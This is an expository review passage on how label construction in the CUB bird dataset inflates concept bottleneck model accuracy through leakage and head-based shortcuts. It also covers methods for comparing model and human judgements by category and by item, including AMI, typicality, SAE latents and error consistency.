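Majority voting within a species removes random labeling errors. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, and if workers made independent mistakes on 20% of them, the majority label would almost never be wrong. This works only if every bird of the species has the same property and each photograph shows it.

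### How often the labels conflict

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the class-level labels with the original image labels. The two sets of labels agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Among the roughly 55% of labels that workers had marked as definite, agreement rose only to 84%.

Workers who erred at random on 18% of labels would produce 82% agreement even if all birds of a species were identical, so that figure alone doesn't show that the vote was a mistake. But the audit found lower agreement for features that are often out of sight, such as details of the tail, and random errors would not depend on visibility. The small gain from keeping only definite labels also suggests that hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the disagreement.

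In 64% to 65% of the conflicts, the worker saw the concept but the class-level label marks it as absent. This happens, for example, when only a minority of a species has a white belly, or when most workers write "rufous" and the rest write "red", so we can't tell from this figure how much of the conflict comes from real differences between birds.

Models trained on class-level labels appear very accurate. Koh and colleagues reported concept errors of about 3% and an F1 score of 0.92, so the models also found the concepts that were present. In the audit, an ordinary bottleneck model matched 95% of the class-level labels but only 81% of the image labels. A model that copied each species' labels would score about 82% on the image labels, so 81% is no evidence that the model used the relevant parts of the image.

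Saralajew and colleagues tested three kinds of model, and none agreed better with the image labels after training on them than after training on the class-level labels. The ordinary model reached 80% agreement, with an AUROC of only 0.64. This supports Koh and colleagues' complaint that the image labels are noisy. CUB's image labels contain many errors, while its class-level labels leave out all variation within a species.

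Researchers who use the voted labels as a reference for other annotators face the same difficulty. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, label images of CUB birds one by one. Its recall was 0.92 and its precision 0.21 against the class-level labels. Some of its apparent false positives may be correct for the image, but probably not most of them, because such conflicts between label and image affect only about 12% of pairs in the audit, while LLaVA seems to have answered yes roughly four times as often as the class-level labels are positive.

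### Species accuracy from concepts alone

A bottleneck model that used only the concepts people can see in a photograph could not identify species better than those concepts allow. Saralajew and colleagues estimated this limit by training classifiers on image-level concept labels, without the photographs. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing and more than 70% for common bottleneck models.

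The 37.5% is a rough reference point rather than an upper limit, because errors in the labels lower it and a yes/no label cannot record that a wing is dark brown and not quite black. With class-level labels, the figure would be close to 100%, because each species' list of 112 answers is almost unique. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that replacing all the predicted concepts with class-level values reduced the species error to zero.

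The extra accuracy could come from information that bypasses the concept scores. To test this, the audit trained a probe to predict the species from a model's concept scores and compared the probe's predictions with the model's. The audit included concept embedding models, which represent each concept with both a score and a list of numbers.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores |
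|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding, image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The embedding model clearly uses information that its scores do not contain, because a probe on its full lists of numbers recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy. The small gap for the ordinary model may only reflect how the probe learned.

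However, most of the species information is in the scores themselves, and it remains even when they are rounded to yes or no. After training on class-level labels, the embedding model's rounded scores still identified 69.5% of species. Some researchers recommend rounding to keep unwanted information out of concept scores, but it cannot help much when the pattern of yes/no answers already identifies the species.

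### Information leakage

Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information that does not belong to the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two forms of it. A score for "black wing" may contain too much information about the class, or too much about another concept such as "black tail". The first form is present if

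*I*(score; class) > *I*(label; class)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Measured leakage depends on which labels the model's score is compared with. Suppose two species are equally common, and a black wing is visible in 60% of photographs of the first and in none of the second. The class-level label identifies the species exactly, so it carries 1 bit of information about the species. A score that copies this label also carries 1 bit, so the measured leakage is zero even if the model ignores the wings. The image-level label carries only about 0.4 bits, so the same score leaks 0.6 bits when compared with what the photographs show. Class-level labels encourage a model to recognize the species instead of looking at the wing, and a leakage measure that uses those labels cannot detect this.

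### Restricting each score to a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the species information comes from by limiting how much of the image could affect each score. They divided the image into overlapping patches, scored every patch for every concept and kept the highest score for each concept. A probe then predicted the species from these scores. All the models in this comparison learned from class-level labels.

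| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels wide and high, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area. Restricting the scores to such patches lowers species accuracy by 29 percentage points but concept accuracy by only five. Much of the information in the original scores must therefore have come from outside any single patch.

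The drop probably overstates somewhat how much the model relies on the shortcut, because limiting it to small patches also removes legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a body or the pattern of a whole wing. A five-point drop in concept accuracy means about six more wrong answers per image, out of 112. Saralajew and colleagues also warn that the networks may differ in more than patch size.

They point out that 43% is close to the 37% that the human image labels support. This match is weaker than it looks, because the 43% comes from training on class-level labels, and the same design reached only 25% with image labels.

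Training the model jointly on concepts and species raised its accuracy with 33-pixel patches from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Training on species had pushed the concept scores towards whatever separates the species.

The models do not seem to get much of their information about concepts from the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The concept error was still only about 7%, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for a model without concepts. Several species share each concept, so a background that identifies one species is a poor guide to the concept. The information more likely comes from other parts of the bird.

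### Heads in place of wings and tails

When a model scores small patches, researchers can see exactly which patch produced each score. CUB also records the positions of body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part the concept describes. They did this for the 33-pixel model, using only images where the part was visible, the worker was fairly certain that the concept was present, and the model also predicted it.

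| Part named in the concept | Near the part, class-level training | Near the part, image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

After class-level training, the model mostly focused on the head, even for concepts about the body, wings or tail. A model that always focused on the head would also do well on head concepts, so the 80% for those concepts doesn't show that the model learned them better.

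Class-level labels explain why a model can predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. If every photograph of a species has the label "yellow belly", any patch that identifies the species also predicts the label. A distinctive head, for example, predicts it even when the belly is hidden. When each image is labelled separately, the head predicts the label less reliably, because photographs that show the same kind of head can have different belly labels.

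The audit ran a stricter test on pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The highest-scoring patch was closer to the correct part than to the other one 52% of the time after class-level training and 57% after image-level training, where chance is 50%.

In another test, the team blurred the part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. For the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, the average fall was 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than after blurring a random area. The size of the fall varied widely between parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

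The concept embedding model hardly reacted at all. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and hiding the correct part lowered them by 0.034, only 0.003 more than hiding an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of these cases. Someone reading the concept scores would not have seen why. (A score very close to 1 can stay there even after the model has lost some of the evidence, so the small drop may partly reflect the scale.)

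### When information beyond the concepts helps

A list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to identify a class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models should be allowed to use the missing information as long as people can still correct the concepts. A model limited to an incomplete list may be too inaccurate for anyone to want to use.

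For leakage to be "benign", the additional part of the model must supply what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept must stay in the place that a person changes when correcting it. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong class after all the concepts have been set to their labelled values, so the model has to learn to use corrections instead of ignoring them.

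Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled features identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate, and corrections improved the larger model too. On average, 4.3 of the larger model's five most heavily weighted features for each species were also in the smaller model's top five. Without the added training term, the overlap was only 2.0, and corrections were no longer useful for some leaky models.

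This is good evidence that a model with additional information can still be corrected, but it doesn't show that a "black wing" score depends on the wing. A score based on the head could pass all these tests if every bird of a species had the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but argue that researchers must find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

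### What happens when a person corrects a score

When a person corrects a score, the correction works as intended only if *f* uses the new value in the sense the person meant. If *f* has learned to treat a high "black wing" score as a sign that the bird is probably a black tern, a truthful correction can cause a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, this could happen with the 40 photographs without a visible black wing, because the correct score for the image differs from the score that *f* associates with the species.

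Shin and colleagues found such a case among CUB's black terns. Most of the photographs show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. The majority vote labeled them all black, and the model then tended to identify the minority birds correctly only if it wrongly predicted black underparts. For these birds, a person who corrected the score from black to white could make a correct species prediction wrong, while changing it from white to black would help.

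Majority voting still improved average accuracy considerably, but at the expense of inputs that differ from most of their class. Shin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that predicts occupation from photographs and uses race as one of its concepts. If most physicians in the data are white, a majority vote labels every physician as white. The model might then recognise an Asian physician only by first misclassifying his race. The example is deliberately extreme, but a high average score would hide this kind of error.

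Hidden parts cause a different error. In simulated corrections on CUB, researchers often set a concept to "absent" if the photograph doesn't show the part. But class-level labels mark a black tern's wings as black even when they are out of view, so *f* learns to classify black terns with that concept present. Shin and colleagues applied these corrections to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so they should have changed nothing. The species error rose to more than seven times its original level. Leaving the scores of hidden parts unchanged avoids this.

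Most published figures for the benefit of corrections come from simulated experts. On CUB, the simulated expert usually supplies the class-level label. Together, these labels identify the species, so each correction reveals part of the answer and may include facts that the photograph does not show. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their results were optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

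The number of corrections needed also depends on their order. Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the species error when they chose concepts at random, but 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted scores were most uncertain. Starting with these concepts saves work if the corrections are right, but it does not change what the labels mean.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts made about half of their changes to concepts to correct errors and the rest for other reasons. Someone who changes "black wing" to learn how the model reasons will draw the wrong conclusion if the score for that concept depends on the head.

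Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections with 342 people, who each tried to tell two species of sparrow apart in ten photographs. People were right 73% of the time without help, 79% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with six concept scores that they could correct. Accuracy with the concept scores was significantly higher than without help, but not significantly higher than with the answer alone.

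Participants changed 33% of the wrong scores and 5% of the correct ones. They identified 88% of the birds when they changed at least one score and 79% when they changed none, but they chose when to intervene, so the changes may not have caused all of the difference. About a third of the participants who could change scores never did. In a similar study with fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, people again changed wrong scores more often than correct ones, but their accuracy did not improve.

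Bogani and colleagues selected sparrow photographs that clearly showed all six concepts and checked the labels by hand, because a bird photographed from behind can still be labeled "striped breast". Their result therefore applies to photographs that match their labels. In ordinary use, people would also have to correct scores for birds seen from behind and for birds that don't look like most of their species.

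## Comparing models with people by category and by item

A concept bottleneck model has one score for each named concept, so researchers can check the scores one at a time. Most models have no such scores, so many researchers compare the whole model with people, using either which inputs it represents as similar or which items it gets wrong. Several have measured agreement both by category and by single item, and the two results often differ.

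### Grouping words into categories

To test whether a language model groups words as people do, researchers take the list of activations that each word produces, known as its embedding. A clustering algorithm sorts the words into as many groups as there are human categories, putting words with similar embeddings together. The groups have no names, so researchers cannot simply count correct answers. They calculate mutual information instead, which here is how much knowing a word's group reduces uncertainty about its category. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this for chance in the same way as kappa:

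AMI = (mutual information − amount expected by chance) / (maximum − amount expected by chance)

AMI is 1 if the groups match the categories exactly and about 0 if the groups are random. It is not the share of words in the right group. If an algorithm sorts the names of 100 birds and 100 vehicles into two groups, each with 90 words of one kind and 10 of the other, 90% of the words are in the right group but AMI is about 0.53. If the split is 75 to 25, AMI is only about 0.19. The relation between AMI and the share of words in the right group also changes with the number of categories.

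Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from three 1970s psychology studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. AMI averaged about 0.45 for the models' context-independent input embeddings. It averaged about 0.55 in each model's best layer, though this figure is slightly optimistic because the layer was chosen by its score. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger.

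### Typicality within a category

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. To see whether a model makes the same distinction, researchers rank the members of a category by typicality and compare the human order with the model's. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

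For example, people might rank five birds as robin, sparrow, hawk, chicken and penguin, from most to least typical. If the model's order is penguin, robin, hawk, sparrow and chicken, the rank correlation is −0.1. The same model could still put all five in one group with no other words, so a model can match people's categories perfectly without matching their typicality rankings.

To measure how typical a model considered an item, such as "robin", Shani and colleagues compared the item's embedding with that of its category name, "bird". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, but most decoder models, the type that generates text, were below 0.15. The layers that best matched human categories did worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

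This is good evidence that embedding similarity does not reproduce human typicality, but weaker evidence that models lack information about typicality. The category test compares items with one another, while the typicality test compares them with a category name, and the embedding of "bird" may not lie at the centre of the embeddings of birds. Comparing each item with the average embedding of the items in its category would distinguish between these explanations.

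Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people. They score a grouping by adding up the information needed to specify its groups and the spread of the embeddings within them, and a lower score is better. The groups made by clustering the models' embeddings scored better than human categories. But the clustering algorithm is designed to find groups with little spread in those same embeddings, so its groups have an advantage over categories that people formed for other reasons.

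### Sets of SAE latents

People can interpret many SAE latents, so latents might match human concepts better than raw embeddings do. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated both tests using the set of latents active on each word. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If "robin" and "sparrow" each activated 40 latents and shared 20, their similarity would be 20/60, or 0.33.

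| Similarity measure | Match with human categories (AMI) | Match with human typicality (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings (Shani and colleagues) | about 0.45 on average | below 0.2 for most models |
| Best layer for categories (Shani and colleagues) | about 0.55 | weaker than for input embeddings |
| Sets of SAE latents (Bolik and colleagues) | best value below the best for embeddings | around 0 in most categories |

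The SAE sets matched people no better than embeddings did, either by category or by item. They were closer to the similarities in the model's activations than to human typicality. The main results are for a small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, but the category result was similar in many other settings.

A set of latents can match poorly as a whole even when some of its latents are good, because the measure gives every active latent the same weight, however weak its activation or irrelevant its meaning. For example, a word might activate an excellent latent for birds along with 50 others that respond to its spelling or position.

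Bolik and colleagues then checked whether the set of active latents changes as a person would expect when the input changes slightly. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". They built 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five adjectives, and compared the latents active on the noun each time. The sets changed much more than people's idea of the object would. A feature active on "shovel" alone may therefore be inactive on the same word in a longer phrase, which a test with isolated words would miss. In a top-*k* SAE, some loss is unavoidable because the number of active latents is fixed.

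### Agreement on one input at a time

AMI and rank correlation each give one number for a whole set of items. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) introduces a score for each input. Two networks can arrange images the same way but along different axes, so the method first rotates each network's activations to fit an average of all the networks. It then measures how similar each image's rotated activations are across networks.

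Saha and colleagues tested 21 image classifiers on 5,000 images that they had not used to find the rotations. For an image in one network, the closest match in another was the same image 64% to 87% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. The networks agreed most on typical images and least on cluttered or unusual ones, but typicality was measured by closeness to the category's average in the networks' own activations, not by human judgement. Agreement did not differ significantly by human measures of how memorable, nameable or recognisable the images were. Agreement among networks on an image therefore does not show that people would agree with them.

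### Training on human similarity

Researchers can also train a model to match human similarity judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out. A model pairs the two most similar images, and the remaining image is its choice.

Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large vision model to predict human choices. They used this "teacher" to estimate the choices people would make on AligNet, a much larger collection of image triplets, and trained other vision models on those estimates. They then tested the models on new human judgements of three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets showed broadly different things, fine triplets showed things from one category, and class-boundary triplets tested whether the model could detect the boundary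 between categories. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Type of triplet | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Training helped most with coarse distinctions. Before training, one classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After training, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. On fine distinctions, training raised the weaker models' scores, but the highest score stayed at 62.9%.

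Some scores exceed the agreement between people because the target for each triplet was the majority's choice, not one person's.

The rows of the table differ in how abstract the distinction is, but every score is calculated from single triplets. Even the results for coarse triplets therefore measure per-item agreement, not category-level agreement. A model can do badly on individual judgements about broad categories, as several did here, and well on judgements about narrow ones.

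Training also brought the models closer to people on which triplets are difficult. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's response times as a sign of uncertainty and compared them with how close to equal the model's similarities within each triplet were. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. This is a stricter test than the percentages because it also measures whether the model reproduces differences in difficulty between triplets on which people make the same choice.

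### Errors by object and by image

Other researchers compare the mistakes that models and people make. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) showed people, macaque monkeys and image classifiers pictures of 24 objects on unrelated backgrounds. On each trial, people saw a picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it contained. The researchers collected more than a million trials from 1,472 people and five monkeys.

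The object-level comparison measures how well each observer can tell one object from the others, averaged over all pictures of that object. The image-level comparison measures this for single pictures and subtracts the average for pictures of the same object. The subtraction matters because people and networks might both do worse on dogs than on zebras without doing worse on the same dog pictures.

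| Picture | People correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra A | 95% | 85% |
| Zebra B | 85% | 95% |
| Dog A | 75% | 65% |
| Dog B | 65% | 75% |

People and the network have the same average for each object, 90% for zebras and 70% for dogs. Across the four pictures, the correlation between people and the network is 0.6. After subtracting the object averages, it is −1, because the network does worse on the picture of each object that people find easier. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between zebras and dogs, as in the earlier split of covariance into between-category and within-category parts.

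In the real data, the networks accurately predicted which objects people and monkeys confuse, but every network differed significantly from both at the level of individual images. The object's size, position, pose and contrast did not explain this difference, and simple changes to the networks did not remove it.

Results for single pictures are noisier than averages over many, which alone could produce such a gap. To limit this noise, Rajalingham and colleagues collected about 1,400 human trials for each of the 240 main pictures. A separate group of five people largely reproduced the larger group's pattern at both levels, so the differences between pictures were real. Other primates show fairly similar differences. In *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, performance on single images correlated at 0.77 between macaques and people and at 0.73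 between marmosets and people.

### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa computed on whether each of two observers is right or wrong on each item. If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images and their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be wrong on four. If both are wrong on the same ten, kappa is 0.38.

Error consistency records only whether each observer was right or wrong on each input. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. Like any kappa pooled across classes, it can also be positive merely because both observers make more errors on cats than on trucks. Computing it within each class avoids this problem.

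Estimates of error consistency are often very uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues simulated confidence intervals because later statisticians had found an error in Cohen's original formula. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses a bootstrap instead, and concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real but that the measure is too noisy to separate one model from another. For two observers who are each right 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.4, a 95% interval would extend about 0.27 either way with 80 images and about 0.08 with 1,000. The paper also provides a way to simulate observers with a chosen consistency, so that researchers can work out how many images they need before running an experiment.

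### Recognising silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* applies error consistency to 45 vision models, including general-purpose ones such as Claude and Gemini. In one of its four tasks, models identified objects from 80 black silhouettes, choosing among 16 answers. Ten people had already done the same task.

Kappa averaged 0.489 across the 45 possible pairs of people and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because each model was compared with the average of all ten people, which could be easier to match than one person.

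The study also makes a fairer comparison by scoring each person against the average of the other nine. The mean is then 0.487, almost the same as for pairs, but the range narrows to 0.313–0.616. The strongest models therefore score above the typical person and within the human range. Comparing them with the pairs leads to the right conclusion about the average but exaggerates how far they fall below the best human result.

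Averaging across people makes little difference to the mean here because, for each image, the model's agreement with the share of people who were right is exactly the average of its agreement with each person. Only the correction for chance differs, which changed the models' scores by at most 0.013. This equality does not hold for correlations with average ratings.

A model's accuracy poorly predicted whether its errors matched people's. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of them reached the average kappa between people. The models' ranks on accuracy and on kappa correlated at 0.38.

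Part of this gap is unavoidable. A very accurate model makes too few mistakes to share all of those that people make, which limits its kappa, although the study describes accuracy and kappa as free to vary independently. People were right 71.9% of the time on average, so a model that was right on 90% of silhouettes could not have a kappa above 0.44 with them, even if all its mistakes were on images that nobody recognised. That is below the average between people, so a model that falls short of the human average doesn't necessarily struggle with different images than people do.

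The results also depend on the task. Across the study's four tasks, which include finding the odd colour and counting groups of coloured points, the rank correlation between models' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. With only five silhouettes of each object, it is hard to tell whether a model shares people's difficulty with particular pictures or only with particular objects.

### Images that divide models

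Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four image classifiers with adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when someone makes tiny changes to an image to fool it. They used an image generator and a search algorithm to produce 1,008 images on which two of the four models confidently gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people judged each image, choosing between the same two answers and stating how certain they were.

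| Images and judgements | Model agrees with a person | Majority of other people agrees with that person |
|---|---|---|
| All images made to divide this model from another | 49–51% | 85–87% |
| The same images, when the person was "certain" | 48–53% | 93–94% |

The models therefore agreed with people about half the time, the rate expected from guessing, even when people were certain. The models did no better on the images on which all ten people agreed. The human figures rule out the possibility that the images were too strange for anyone to classify.

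But the experiment's design partly determines these near-chance scores. The two models being compared always give opposite answers, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them. The four models' scores must therefore average about 50%, however certain people are. The experiment could still have found one model that people usually agreed with, but it didn't. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who saw the images as one of the models did, that model agreed with the simulated people 86% to 88% of the time. The near-chance scores show that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others, but they don't show that the models guess on ordinary images.

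Images made to cause disagreement among other models give a better estimate of how well a model matches people. The same four models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on these images. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more robust models that were not used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. This gap is much smaller than the one on targeted images, but it compares individuals with individuals, and the design of the images does not guarantee it. The images are still unusually difficult for this type of model, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

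### Predicting what happens in a video

Two observers with the same overall accuracy can differ in every category and on many items. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people and models watched the start of 1,200 simulated videos and predicted whether two objects would touch. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

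The near match hides differences between the eight types of scene. The model was 11.8 percentage points better than people on scenes with linked objects, but 10.5 points worse on falling dominoes and 11.8 points worse on rolling and sliding. These gaps nearly cancel in the overall figure. (The rolling and sliding result is less certain, because some of those scenes are sensitive to how the software draws them.)

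The majority vote among eight versions of the model differed from the majority vote among about 100 people on 26.4% of single videos. Li and colleagues compared this with agreement within each group, using kappa.

| Majority votes compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One half of the people and the other half | 0.906 |
| Four versions of the model and the other four | 0.796 |
| All versions of the model and all the people | 0.484 |

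The 0.906 is a fair ceiling only for predicting the majority answer, because it does not measure agreement between two individuals. If 70% of people expect contact in a video, two individuals will give the same answer 58% of the time, but two groups of 50 will almost always have the same majority answer.

The model's 0.796 also needs care because the eight versions are probes trained from different random starting points on the same unchanged video model, so they are much more alike than different models would be. When Li and colleagues compared the majority votes of three different models, each pair agreed on about 72% to 77% of videos. V-JEPA2, the model closest to people, agreed with them on 73.6%. By this measure, the models were hardly closer to one another than V-JEPA2 was to people, although they shared more of their errors with one another.

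The 0.484 measures agreement on the answers rather than error consistency, so the many videos that people and the model both get right raise it. With two possible answers, they give the same answer exactly when they are both right or both wrong, which happened on 73.6% of videos. If the majority votes are about as accurate as the averages above, unrelated errors would produce 61% agreement, and error consistency is about 0.3. People and the model thus share only a few more difficulties than their accuracy implies.

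Some of the disagreement seems to come from having to predict what happens after the clip stops. In the few videos where the objects were already touching at that point, people and the model disagreed 10.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% in the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies on visible cues, while people simulate what happens next. The result is consistent with this explanation, but contact that has already happened is also easier to judge.

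### From outputs to features

Studies of errors compare outputs rather than internal features, and a network can give the same answers as people while using features that match no human concept. The studies by Rajalingham and colleagues and by Li and colleagues come closer to comparing features, because their outputs came from probes trained on a network's activations. But those probes combined many activations and learned from correct answers, so their errors reveal little about any one neuron or SAE latent.

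The method of separating the levels does carry over. To apply it to an anger feature, a researcher would have several people label each message, then record the share who saw anger and the feature's activation on that message. Correlating the two measures' averages across types of mail gives the category-level match. Subtracting each type's averages from the values for its messages and correlating what remains gives the within-category match.

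Each of the two correlations needs its own human ceiling, which can be estimated by computing the same correlation between two halves of the panel. Averages over hundreds of messages are much more reliable than the share of five people who call one message angry. A feature that tracked anger equally well at both levels would therefore still have a higher correlation over categories. Without the ceilings, a researcher could mistake that difference for a failure on single inputs.

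Researchers could also adapt the search for images on which models disagree. If two features both seem to represent anger, researchers could collect messages on which only one fires and ask people to label them. Each label would support one feature over the other, so a small number of messages could show which is closer to human judgement. Ordinary mail might contain very few such messages. Researchers would still need a representative sample to estimate precision and recall, because messages chosen for disagreement make both features look worse than they are.
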